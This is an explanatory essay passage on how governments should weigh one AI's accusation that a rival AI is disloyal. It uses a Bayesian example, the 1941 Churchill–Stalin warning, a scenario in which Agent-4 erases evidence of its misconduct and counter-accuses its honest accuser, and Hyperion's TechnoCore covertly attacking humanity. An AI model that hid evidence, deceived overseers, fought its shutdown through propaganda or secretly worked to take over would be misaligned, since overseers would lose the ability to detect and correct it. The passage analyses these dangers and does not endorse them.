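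The difficulty is that a rival has reason to accuse the leading AI whether or not the accusation is true. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that their AI is disloyal. A competitor's AI would accuse it 95% of the time if it were disloyal, but also 70% of the time if it were loyal, because its makers would like to win the contract. After hearing the accusation, the officials should raise their estimate to

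(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 13%

If the accuser made false accusations only 5% of the time, the same calculation would give 68%. An AI with a record of honesty about its competitors would therefore be much more useful than one that was only clever.

Governments have ignored true warnings for this reason before. In April 1941 Winston Churchill warned Stalin that German forces were moving towards the Soviet border. Stalin suspected that Britain wanted to drag him into its war, and the invasion in June took his army by surprise. An American president who heard about Agent-5 from DeepCent-2 would have at least as much reason to be suspicious.

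The accused AI can also defend itself. In the early 2026 scenario, Elara-3 is right about Agent-4, but Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. America still shuts Agent-4 down, but many other governments prefer Agent-4's claim that this was for refusing to serve American dominance. The AI Futures Project thinks that an honest AI still has an advantage in such a dispute, because a false story contains inconsistencies that a true one doesn't. This advantage helps only if people have the time and the means to look for them.

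In Dan Simmons's novels *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), the hidden rulers are divided. The novels are set in the distant future, when a society of AIs called the TechnoCore advises humanity's government and runs the portals through which people travel instantly between worlds. *The Hyperion Cantos by Dan Simmons* (Webb, 2019) lists three factions within the TechnoCore. The Volatiles want to get rid of humanity, the Stables want to keep living alongside it, and the Ultimates would make way for a new order reached by negotiation.

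The Core attacks human worlds while making it look like an invasion by the Ousters, a branch of humanity that lives in space. Its secret comes out partly through an AI modelled on the poet John Keats. According to Webb, the Stables built the Keats AIs for their own purposes, but the AIs turned out to identify with people. One of the AIs tells the head of the government, Meina Gladstone, that the Core lives inside the portal network.

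Gladstone also has evidence that doesn't come from an AI. A diplomat reports that the Ousters deny attacking, and an autopsy on a supposed Ouster shows that the body destroys itself as the Core's artificial bodies do. She has the whole network blown up, which cuts hundreds of worlds off from one another, and a mob kills her in the riots that follow. The later novels reveal that the Core survived and has been working in secret through the Catholic Church.
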